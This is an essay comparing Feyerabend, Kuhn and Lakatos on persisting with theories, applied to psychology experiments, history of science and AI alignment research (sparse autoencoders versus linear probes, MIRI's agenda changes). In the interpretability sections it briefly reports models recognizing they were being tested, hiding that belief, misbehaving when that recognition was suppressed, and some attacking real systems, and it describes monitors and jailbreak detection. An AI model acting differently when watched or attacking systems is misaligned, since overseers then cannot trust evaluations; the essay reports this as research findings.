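In 1992, Eric Freedman had individuals and groups of four work on Wason's task, with instructions to test either one hypothesis at a time or two. The groups did better than the individuals. Groups testing two hypotheses were also more likely to find the rule than groups testing one, and made more use of tests that could tell the two hypotheses apart. This fits Rowbottom's suggestion that a community can be critical even if each member concentrates on one idea. But four people bring more ideas and catch more mistakes than one person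 does, so Freedman's groups might have done better than the individuals for reasons unrelated to rival hypotheses.

Takeshi Okada and Herbert Simon looked more closely at how people make discoveries together. They used a task that the psychologist Kevin Dunbar had based on François Jacob and Jacques Monod's Nobel Prize-winning work on how genes control one another. Dunbar had taught students some molecular biology and let them run simulated experiments. The students expected to find a gene that switches others on, but the right answer was one that switches them off. In Dunbar's first study, some of the students who tried to explain the surprising results found the answer, while none of those who kept looking for evidence of their original idea did.

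Okada and Simon gave this task to individuals and to pairs in 1997. Pairs were more successful, and they put more effort into discussing hypotheses, alternatives and reasons. Discussion helped only when participants also did the crucial experiments. Together with Dunbar's results, these findings favour a modest form of proliferation, in which somebody asks what else could explain a puzzling result and then checks. They give less support to Feyerabend where he disagrees with Kuhn, because the students looked for alternatives after their first idea ran into trouble, as Kuhn advised.

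### When results may be wrong

In most of these tasks the experimenter's answers are always correct. In 1986 Michael Gorman had groups of volunteers play a card game in which players have to discover the rule for which card may follow another. He told some groups that up to a fifth of the results might be wrong, although all of them were correct. These groups could then protect a false hypothesis by calling a contrary result an error, and looking for refutations became a less reliable way to find the rule. In later experiments Gorman found that it helped to repeat a test before interpreting the result.

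His groups faced a small version of Duhem's problem. Feyerabend was right that experiments can mislead, and physicists were right to keep relativity despite Miller's result. But people who know that some results are wrong can use this as an excuse to dismiss any result they dislike. Repeating a test helps by catching accidental errors, but it doesn't catch a mistake that every experimenter makes in the same way, such as trying to measure the speed of a Brownian particle from how far it moves in a second.

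Most of the volunteers were students, whose careers and reputations did not depend on a hypothesis about playing cards. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) studied people who did have something at stake, asking 75 journal reviewers to judge manuscripts that described identical procedures but reported different results. Reviewers were strongly biased against manuscripts whose results went against their own theoretical views, and they agreed poorly with one another. This bias is worse than private stubbornness because it affects other people's work. A reviewer who endorses a theory can keep a rival's evidence out of print while sincerely believing that the methods were weak.

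An hour-long puzzle can't show whether a rival theory is worth twenty years of work. The volunteers knew that a simple rule existed and that the experimenter could tell them whether they had found it. Inventing another hypothesis took them almost no effort, whereas developing a rival to Newton's theory of gravity took a physicist years. These experiments provide some evidence about how people choose tests and respond to the results, but not about how many people in a field should work on rival theories.

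Some scientists have recently worked with their rivals to test competing theories. In 2025 a large group of neuroscientists published a test of two leading theories of consciousness. Supporters of both theories had helped design the experiments and had committed to predictions in advance. The group recorded brain activity in 256 people. Some predictions of each theory succeeded, but others failed, including important ones on both sides. Neither side gave up its theory. The project shows that rivals can help each other specify what would count as a failure, but that a failure agreed on in advance does not force anyone to abandon a theory.

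### Testing philosophers against history

In the 1980s Larry Laudan and several colleagues tried to test theories about science the way scientists test theories about nature. In *Scientific Change* (1986), they collected about 250 claims, mainly from Kuhn, Feyerabend, Lakatos and Laudan himself. They replaced "paradigm" and "research programme" with the neutral phrase "guiding assumptions" to make the claims directly comparable.

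The list makes these philosophers' disagreements easier to see. All four held that scientists never reject a set of guiding assumptions without an available alternative. But Kuhn thought competition between such sets was the exception, while the other three thought it was the rule. Kuhn also claimed that new sets appear only after scientists have begun to doubt the old one. Feyerabend and Laudan claimed that scientists seriously explore a new set long before it overcomes the old one. The list also includes Feyerabend's claim that scientists can often find a theory's difficulties only by developing a rival.

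Arthur Donovan, Larry Laudan and Rachel Laudan then commissioned historical studies to test 32 of these claims. Their book *Scrutinizing Science* (1988) contains 16 of the studies, ranging from Galileo's support for Copernicus to twentieth-century particle physics. Deborah Mayo wrote the one on Brownian motion. The editors concluded that large-scale theories are as important in the physical sciences as Kuhn and the others had claimed. They found no good basis for the common claims that successful new predictions are especially important and that anomalies are insignificant.

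Whether the conclusion about anomalies counts against tenacity depends on what "insignificant" means. *The Laws of Scientific Change*, a chapter in an open textbook, says that historical studies often show communities tolerating anomalies remarkably well, and gives Mercury's orbit as an example. Astronomers took Mercury's excess motion seriously enough to search for Vulcan for decades, but they kept Newton's theory, as the principle of tenacity recommends. Historians could therefore find that scientists care a great deal about anomalies in every case they study without this counting against tenacity.

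The project attracted a lot of criticism. Cushing (1989), in *The justification and selection of scientific theories*, approved of testing such theories against history but doubted that checking many separate claims from a massive list was the right way to do it. Perry (2022), in notes on the first chapter of *Scrutinizing Science*, points out that all the cases come from the physical sciences and that each has only one author. The choice of cases is also a problem because Feyerabend had built his argument on Galileo and Brownian motion, and Lakatos had used Michelson and Morley. Testing their claims on the same episodes may show that they got the history wrong, but it can't show how common such episodes are.

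McAllister (2018), in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*, thinks the whole method was unsuitable. Most of the 32 claims concern matters of degree, such as whether a theory gains more support by solving problems it was not invented to solve. A historian who studies one episode closely can suggest why it turned out as it did, but needs many episodes to find out whether two things usually go together. McAllister also quotes the philosopher Joseph Pitt's dilemma that philosophers who choose a case because it illustrates their point may have bent the history to fit, while those who start from the case have no good reason to generalize from it.

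The same applies to the historical argument for Kuhn's claim that scientists never drop a theory without a replacement. As *On the Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis* explains, Kuhn offered this claim partly as "simply a statement of historical fact". To test it, historians would have to list abandoned theories without knowing beforehand what had replaced them. To test Feyerabend's claim about rivals, they would need a similar list of anomalies and would have to record whether anyone had recognized each one before the rival theory appeared.

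Tenacity and proliferation are advice, and even a perfect survey would show only what scientists have done. *The Kuhnian mode of HPS* argues that historical facts can suggest norms for science but cannot justify them. That is right if the survey only counts how often scientists kept theories or worked on rivals. A survey that also recorded which of those scientists succeeded would provide evidence about whether the advice works.

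### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth gains acceptance because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, the scientists who practise tenacity are mostly old, and a rival theory is accepted only after they die.

Historians have tested whether younger scientists accept new theories sooner. McAllister describes a 1978 study in which David Hull and two colleagues examined how soon 67 British scientists accepted evolution after Darwin published in 1859. The average age in 1859 was 39.6 for those who had accepted it by 1869 and 48.1 for those who had not. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation, and among those who changed their minds, the older scientists did so as quickly as the younger. In a similar study of 69 French chemists for *Scrutinizing Science*, the historian Carleton Perrin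 concluded that the younger chemists had not been quicker to switch from phlogiston to Lavoisier's theory.

A leading scientist might also hold back rivals in other ways, for example by discouraging people from entering the field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for this in the life sciences. From 12,935 eminent researchers, most of them chosen for their funding, citations, patents or honours, they identified 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. Half had died at 61 or younger. They identified these researchers' subfields using software that groups articles by subject, regardless of who wrote or cited them. They then compared each subfield with similar ones whose eminent researchers were still alive.

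The comparison matters because most fields grow anyway. Suppose outsiders publish 100 articles a year in each of two subfields. After a star scientist in one subfield dies, the numbers rise to 115 there and 106 in the other. The death can explain only 9 of the 15 extra articles, and this assumes that the two subfields would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

After a star scientist died, the star's former collaborators published fewer articles in the subfield and other scientists published more. In a working version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues put the average increase among non-collaborators at 8.6 per cent. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. This surprised the researchers, who had thought competitors within the subfield might take over. The newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited.

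Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep people out. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge someone so eminent, since most of the new work appeared in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Less of it appeared where the star's close colleagues could still limit access to money or publication. A lottery like the one Shaw proposes would help with that control over access but probably not with the reluctance, because people who are afraid to challenge a star won't apply.

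The study is the best evidence so far that a field can have fewer new approaches than it could use, for reasons unrelated to their quality. It is weaker evidence for Feyerabend's kind of proliferation. Azoulay and colleagues describe the life sciences in these years as normal science within a settled framework, so few of the newcomers can have proposed a new basic theory. The study also doesn't show that the stars were wrong, or even stubborn. In a 2015 summary, the same researchers wrote that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long", but that judgment depends on treating citations as a measure of progress. The newcomers also gave up work in the fields they came from, and if that work would have been equally good, science as a whole may have gained little.

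Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their result to fields organized very differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are tiny, or particle physics, where a few enormous teams do most of the research. Their data are public, so others can check the calculations or draw the boundaries between subfields differently. A more direct test of proliferation would follow the newcomers' ideas for several decades and record how many contradicted what the star had taught, and how many of those turned out to be right.

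## A test case from AI alignment: sparse autoencoders

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Interpretability research studies what happens inside those systems, partly because a system can behave well in a test for the wrong reasons. From 2023 many interpretability researchers worked on one method, the sparse autoencoder. In early 2025 some researchers who had worked extensively on it compared it with a much simpler method, and one team published its reasons for moving to other work. Historians usually have to reconstruct such reasons long afterwards, so this is a good case for asking what Feyerabend, Kuhn and Lakatos would have advised at the time.

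### Looking for concepts inside a language model

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers called activations. Some of these numbers are the outputs of simple units called neurons. An obvious way to study a model is to find out what each neuron responds to, but this often failed. For example, Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a single neuron that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

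The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons. Two neurons, for example, could represent three concepts as three arrows 120 degrees apart. The concepts would interfere if several were active together, so the arrangement works well only if each is rarely active. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues therefore reasoned in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) that researchers might recover the directions by looking for a set that could rebuild any activation from only a few of its members.

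A sparse autoencoder is a second network that does this. If x is a list of activations, the autoencoder learns to approximate it as:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding x accurately and penalizes it for using many features at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any text. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it.

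In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied the method to a very small language model, splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Anthropic's summary of the paper called these features better units of analysis than neurons. One feature responded to Arabic script, and turning it up made the model write in Arabic. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If researchers could eventually translate any activation into a short list of named concepts, most other work in interpretability would become easier.

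### Anomalies from within

The people developing the method soon found problems with it. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds a model's activations exactly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that a language model running on the rebuilt activations usually predicts text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Many people had missed this because papers reported the loss on a scale that made it look small. Neel Nanda, who led Google DeepMind's work on the method, replied that the conversion into computing power is difficult, and that nobody really knew how to judge the quality of a sparse autoencoder.

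Features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. *Towards Monosemanticity* had already reported that one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger autoencoder. The larger autoencoder may only be drawing finer distinctions, but then it is unclear which set of features the model uses. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate in some cases it should cover because a more specific feature is active instead. For instance, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "snake" because a feature for snakes already does. Someone who relied on the general feature would miss such cases without knowing it.

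None of this forced anyone to give up. Better training might reduce the errors, and researchers had many ideas for improving it. They published eight versions of the sparse autoencoder between October 2023 and December 2024, and judged them largely by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion held after the first results, one sceptic called those results encouraging but noted that interpretability still failed to explain much of what makes models perform well.

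### The comparison with linear probes

A linear probe is a much simpler tool. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, so a probe can detect only what somebody has decided to look for, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a comparison of how well the two recognize when a user wants help with something harmful. They expected a probe built from a few named features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training examples. They trained their probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 of other kinds. Some contained new jailbreaks, wordings meant to trick a model into complying. Others only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital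 letters.

The team scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single feature could separate even the training prompts. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

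The team also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations. On familiar prompts these scored almost as well as probes on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts they scored 0.048 lower. The autoencoder was therefore discarding information in the original activations that was needed for the task.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test, with 113 tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences. They made the tasks harder in four ways: providing few examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, mislabelling some examples, and changing the kind of text between training and testing. Named features should have helped most in these conditions. For the first two, they selected whichever of several methods did best on a validation set, and found that adding autoencoders to the options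 did not improve the final result on average. For the other two, they compared the methods directly, and ordinary probes did better.

In one failure, a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed to represent living rooms turned out to be mostly a feature for the English phrase "living room". It scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English sentences, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French.

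The result also depended on how good the rival was. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the autoencoder use a whole passage but the linear probe use only its last word or word fragment, the autoencoder won on 19.6 per cent of tasks. After they gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole passage too, the autoencoder won on 8.7 per cent. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they recalled that promising results had repeatedly misled them until they looked for a stronger method for comparison, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win".

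### The case for keeping the method

Both groups thought sparse autoencoders still had uses. One feature separated Smith and colleagues' harmful prompts from their harmless ones because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. This discovery let them correct the data before training the rival method, linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that an ordinary probe can reveal similar faults if researchers run it over a large collection of text and see where it responds. But researchers must do this search deliberately, whereas an autoencoder gives them a list of features to read.

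It is also unclear what a poor score counts against. Smith and colleagues gave several possible explanations for theirs. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts a model uses, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly. The autoencoder may have learned the right concepts poorly, or missed some of them. It may also have represented the accidental patterns as well as the real ones. This is Duhem's problem again, and the first explanation would not count against the theory behind the method.

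Others thought the method needed only improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues cite Gallifant and colleagues, who had changed several details and beaten ordinary probes on safety-related data, although those probes looked at only a single position in the text. A version called the Matryoshka autoencoder had reduced absorption. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the eight versions, the newer ones were at most slightly better at probing, and the difference could have been due to chance.

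Smith and colleagues decided to give the method lower priority. They said their own result alone would not have changed their direction, but other groups had found similar failures when using autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour. They argued that if the method were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where it beats other methods. They thought the field had probably over-invested in it, but they did not think everyone should stop working on it.

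### Advice for early 2025

Interpretability was not a mature science by Kuhn's four conditions. Its researchers could not yet predict much about a model from its features, and they had no theory of why their methods worked when they did. Kuhn would therefore have recommended competing schools and constant criticism. The researchers had instead behaved more as if they already had a paradigm, producing eight versions of one device in about 14 months and sharing a measure of success. Kuhn's warning to social scientists about agreeing on fundamentals too early seems to apply here.

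Lakatos would have judged the programme by its record. Its core was the idea that models represent concepts as directions, only a few of which are active at once. The protective belt included the design and size of the autoencoder and the text used to train it. Most changes to the belt had improved the programme's own measure without leading to new predictions that came true, and the clearest new prediction, about unfamiliar prompts, had failed. He would have called this a bad sign. But the programme was only about 18 months old in its current form, and linear probes could not replace it, because they do not explain what else a model represents. His rules allowed researchers to continue with the programme as long as they admitted its record. Smith and colleagues' report roughly met that condition by making the record public.

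Feyerabend would have asked whether sparse autoencoders were still the most promising method. They were not the most promising way to detect something already known, such as harmful requests, but they may have been the best way to discover what nobody had thought to look for, and tenacity would favour continuing to use them for that. He might have added that the means of judging autoencoders were "out of phase" with the method, much as Galileo had a telescope but no theory of it. He would also have complained that the field had hardly any rivals to superposition.

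All three could have accepted one team's decision to leave. They would have objected if every team had left or if every team had stayed, although Kuhn would have objected to every team staying only because the field was young. Their advice does not specify how many people should have continued. Smith and colleagues were trying to answer that question when they called the field over-invested.

### Whether anyone needed the probes

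Researchers found several of the method's weaknesses without the help of a rival. Bushnaq needed only the original model to show how much the rebuilt activations lose. Splitting appeared as soon as somebody trained a larger autoencoder. Anyone could have found the problem with living rooms by translating a few sentences into French.

The probes made these weaknesses stronger evidence against sparse autoencoders. Without them, a supporter could have said that harmful intent is too vague for any method to detect, or that the model contains no clear information about it. The probes scored above 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts, which rules out both excuses. They also gave the size of the reconstruction error a practical meaning, which the researchers had been unable to supply on their own. This illustrates the weakest of the three claims about rivals, that a rival makes a known anomaly stronger evidence.

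The case also gives some support to practical necessity, because Kantamneni and colleagues believed sparse autoencoders had several advantages, which disappeared only after they had built a better competitor. But they were comparing tools. A linear probe does not contradict superposition, and it also looks for a concept along a direction, so the comparison is not proliferation in Feyerabend's sense. The comparison also took little effort, since researchers had used linear probes for years. The case shows that a field can learn a lot from a strong competing method, but it provides little evidence about whether inventing a competing theory is worthwhile.

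### Pragmatists, holdouts and a new rival

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained the team's wider change of direction. The team had given up on a complete account of how a model works, and recommended choosing tasks that matter for safety, trying the simplest methods first, and checking after about two weeks whether to continue. It thought it had learned little about the value of autoencoders in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* because it had measured reconstruction instead of usefulness.

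Its main example was a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which Anthropic had at first found no misbehaviour. The model often recognized that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted from its activations a direction associated with this recognition, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The best direction came from comparing the activations for a single pair of prompts, and autoencoders did not produce a better one.

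A reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen what their theories would be good for, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that when interpretability has to beat methods that ignore a model's insides, the work that wins survives, whether or not it produces understanding. This is a real drawback, and the DeepMind team agreed that part of the field should follow its curiosity. But it thought that most researchers already did, and tended to persist too long.

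In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argued that researchers should keep pursuing full understanding of models. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. He argued that if people don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working, and future systems may be very different from today's. His group trained small models with few connections rather than relying on sparse autoencoders, and could explain some behaviours with about half a dozen units. A 2022 study of a similarly simple behaviour had needed more than two dozen much larger components. He admitted that every existing method still scored zero on the strictest measures of understanding. One commenter thought full understanding was impossible, because no person could hold that much detail in mind, but still wanted some people to work on it.

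Anthropic moved in the pragmatic direction a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components, but now favoured work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and new needs had also arisen. Models were doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people could no longer rely as much on reading it, and some models had attacked real computer systems, so someone needed to investigate why. These are reasons for choosing different work, and they would hold even if the old agenda's theory were true.

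One of the newer methods keeps the idea of an autoencoder but replaces the list of features with ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Because a description may contain things that are not in the activation, the group checked its findings by other means. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production but are not reliable enough to be the main defence. Sparse autoencoders are also still being developed, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a new version from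 June of that year.

Cammarata helped to establish superposition and later proposed a rival to the theory itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence and that most neurons are understandable as they are. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car detector in an image model that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the model was storing the car there. He now says that nothing later in the model reads the car back out, and that he knows of no second published example. He thinks many neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy".

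In a preliminary audit of one modern language model, Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases and estimates that about 90 per cent of cases show one main job. The typical neuron in the small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The figures are not directly comparable, because the models and the tools have both changed, and Cammarata's estimate also depends on how one counts related jobs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, also finds that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

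This is much closer to what Feyerabend meant by proliferation. Cammarata's theory contradicts the accepted one and revives an approach most of the field had dropped. It also implies that researchers misunderstood what they were seeing when they took the neuron that responded to both cats and cars as evidence for superposition. If he is right, sparse autoencoders were built to untangle something that was not tangled. He calls the theory a working hypothesis, and researchers could test it the way they tested autoencoders, by checking whether probes built from a few neurons match ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar prompts.

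## Deciding whether to persist with an alignment agenda

The researchers who compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes had a fairly easy decision, because they could test both methods on models they already had. Most alignment agendas are harder to evaluate. Feyerabend, Kuhn, Popper and Lakatos also wrote about theories, and a plan for making AI systems safe differs from a theory in ways that affect how their advice applies.

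### How an agenda differs from a theory

An alignment agenda aims to produce a safeguard that works, and it can fail even if the theory behind it is true. For example, the superposition hypothesis could be true and sparse autoencoders might still never make anyone safer. Two agendas can also compete for the same people without contradicting each other. Feyerabend's argument for proliferation is about theories that contradict each other, so it gives less support to having ten agendas that share all their assumptions.

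Mistakes may also do more harm in alignment than in physics. Later physicists can correct a false theory that earlier ones accepted, but if a company relies on a safeguard that fails on a very powerful system, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. Weak reasons can therefore be enough to justify working on a safeguard but not relying on it.

Some claims about future AI systems cannot be tested until those systems exist. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi has compared the problem to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Researchers can experiment on current models, but they then need the auxiliary assumption that the results will hold for stronger ones. Lakatos judged a programme by whether its new predictions came true, and an agenda that relies on claims about future systems may make few predictions that anyone can check.

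The biggest difference may be the deadline. Prout's idea about atomic weights needed about a century and continental drift needed fifty years, but a safeguard has to be ready before the systems that require it. Suppose that agenda A takes ten years and then works with probability 0.8, while agenda B has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in each year. Dangerous systems will arrive in either 5 years or 20. If the two agendas succeed or fail independently, the chances of having a safeguard in time are:

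| Systems arrive in | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 20 years | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

A group that can pursue only one agenda should choose A only if it thinks the later date has a probability above about 0.59. A short deadline is a reason to give up slow agendas, but uncertainty about the deadline is a reason for the field to pursue both slow and fast ones, provided it has enough people. There are few alignment researchers, and Kitcher's model shows that an agenda that needs a critical mass gains almost nothing from its first two or three.

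### What alignment researchers have said about pluralism

In 2022 Shimi, then at the alignment company Conjecture, wrote in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal. He discussed seven agendas, giving a doubt about each and something useful it had produced, and wanted more work on all of them. He thought any single way of looking at the problem soon yields less new evidence, so the field needs people who look at it in different ways.

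Shimi's *Levels of Pluralism* (2022) takes an example from Chang's history of chemistry. When an electric current passes through water, hydrogen appears at one wire and oxygen at the other, sometimes inches away. If the current splits water molecules, it is hard to see why both gases don't appear in the same place. Some chemists thought electricity carried one of the gases invisibly through the water. Others proposed chains of molecules in which neighbours exchanged atoms, and Johann Ritter denied that water was a compound at all. Chemists worked with several rival systems for decades, and Svante Arrhenius eventually built his theory of ions from parts of three of them.

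Shimi doesn't think variety always helps. If most of the evidence about a problem lies in one place, a single approach may be enough, as it was for Newton's mechanics. Comparative linguistics, another of his examples, has reconstructed many of the sounds of the lost ancestor of the Indo-European languages with essentially one method. For alignment, he expects the most from having several approaches and several ways of making the problem precise. He is wary of letting researchers vary the problem itself, because they will drift toward easier ones. This is sensible, but his condition for relying on a single approach is hard to apply, since researchers often find out where the evidence was only after they have solved the problem.

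One reader of the first post also warned that aiming for variety may lead people to produce wacky ideas and stop thinking carefully too early. The same reader pointed out that in the history of science a bad-looking idea counts as a success if it solves any important problem, whereas alignment needs an idea that solves this particular one. This makes the historical record look more encouraging than it should. Another reader wanted a few "oddballs" to try to prove that alignment is impossible, much as Kurt Gödel proved that no formal system could give mathematicians everything they hoped for. Such attempts are closer to what Feyerabend meant by proliferation than Shimi's seven agendas are, because they contradict the assumption, shared by most of the field, that alignment is possible.

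Tan Zhi Xuan, in the talk *AI Alignment, Philosophical Pluralism*, complained that alignment researchers draw on a narrow set of philosophical views, mostly from computer science and the effective altruism movement. A commenter on the written version replied that some of the work Tan wanted fell outside the commenter's definition of alignment. They disagree partly about the goal of alignment. A group that only wants an AI system to do what its user intends can ignore many questions about human values that a group with a broader goal has to answer.

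A reader of another of Shimi's posts suggested that alignment doesn't have its first paradigm yet. If that is right, even Kuhn would recommend competing schools, as he did for other young fields. But where alignment researchers agree on how to measure a failure and which methods to try, their work already looks like normal science.

Shimi also tried to create variety deliberately by running Refine, a 2022 programme meant to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. By his own count, none of the first five participants became that kind of researcher, though he thought they had learned a lot. He blamed this partly on recruiting from the same few websites as everyone else. He also came to doubt the aim, because training people to find new directions leaves the hardest questions to somebody else. Five people are too few to show much about pluralism, but the attempt suggests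 that funding alone does not produce rival agendas.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, has changed its main agenda several times and published its reasons. It turned to alignment around 2003, after its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong to think that greater intelligence implies greater morality. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. In 2017 it moved its main effort to new research directions that involved more engineering.

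MIRI's new research sought a different basis for AI, one that would be easier to align. Current systems learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its errors, and the resulting networks are hard to understand. MIRI kept most of the research private. In late 2019 it reported that donors had helped it double its alignment research team in two years. It felt it was making "steady progress", although the concrete results had been disappointing.

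A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the project had "largely failed". The executive director, Nate Soares, explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had done the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was flawed. He also cited the deadline, arguing that when work is going too slowly to finish in time, researchers are better off switching to something they might finish.

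Some of MIRI's staff left, some tried to rescue the 2017 directions, and others explored new ones. MIRI considered hosting a more diverse set of projects, or committing to one new approach if it found a good enough one. Instead, as MIRI recounted at the end of 2024, it began to scale back its alignment research, and in 2023 it started to turn to governance and public awareness. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI for a long time. MIRI kept a portfolio of research but doubted that technical work would have time to succeed unless new policies slowed AI development.

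Shimi had warned against changing the problem, but MIRI switched from trying to find a safeguard before the deadline to trying to move the deadline. A physicist with a troubled theory has no comparable option. The new problem is closely connected to the old one, since more time would help every slow agenda.

### What the philosophers would have asked MIRI

Duhem's problem suggests that a group in MIRI's position should ask what its failure is evidence against. Each of Soares's three explanations supports a different decision. If the work was badly done, someone should try again in another way, but if the theory was flawed, a better team would fail too. MIRI couldn't tell which explanation was true, so it was reasonable to leave a few people on the rescue and move the rest. As MIRI acknowledged in its update, the rescue used time that could have gone to finding better plans.

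Popper and Watkins accepted stubborn scientists as long as others were free to attack their theories. Hardly anyone outside MIRI could criticize its agenda, because most of the research was private. MIRI did publish some work, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents, but said it was not representative. Critics inside an organisation can find many mistakes, but they usually share its assumptions. The lack of outside criticism seems to me the weakest part of MIRI's case, whatever its reasons for secrecy. Secrecy also makes the agenda harder to revive, because a newcomer who suspects that the theory was sound has little to start from.

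For an alignment agenda, Lakatos's test is whether it has recently achieved results that its supporters predicted. By that standard, "steady progress" with disappointing results was a warning in 2019. MIRI frankly admitted a poor record the next year, as Lakatos required of supporters, though outsiders could read only the verdict and not the evidence. Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standards gave no date for stopping. A group working to a deadline can set a rough date by comparing the time its agenda still needs with the time it expects to have.

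Feyerabend's principle of tenacity raises the question of whether anyone had a more promising agenda than MIRI's. MIRI didn't think so. Its leaders were pessimistic about most of the alternatives too, and they moved away from their own agenda without a replacement. All four philosophers in Laudan's survey claim that scientists never reject their guiding assumptions until they have an alternative. MIRI may not be an exception, because it had mostly stopped pursuing the theory without fully rejecting it, and many of its staff still had some hope that it was right. A group can also pursue the search for a better agenda, which may be the most promising choice when every existing plan looks bad.

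Sunk costs do not seem to have influenced MIRI much. It did not continue with the agenda, even though it had just doubled its team and spent over $7.4 million in 2020, more than it had forecast.

### How much time there is

MIRI's decision depended on a guess about the pace of AI progress, and researchers now have better measurements. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a harder set of tasks. If the trend continued for 18 months, the period that Anthropic's interpretability team now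 plans for, the length would double five times, to 32 times its current value.

AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup. Readers cannot check all of its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

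These figures make MIRI's 2020 decision look better. Its agenda needed the first very powerful systems to be built on new foundations, but six years later developers are still quickly improving systems trained by gradient descent. An agenda that requires everybody to start again would now need a long pause to have much chance. That doesn't show the theory was wrong, and some of its ideas might still help people working on today's models.

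### Cheaper ideas, but not better judgment

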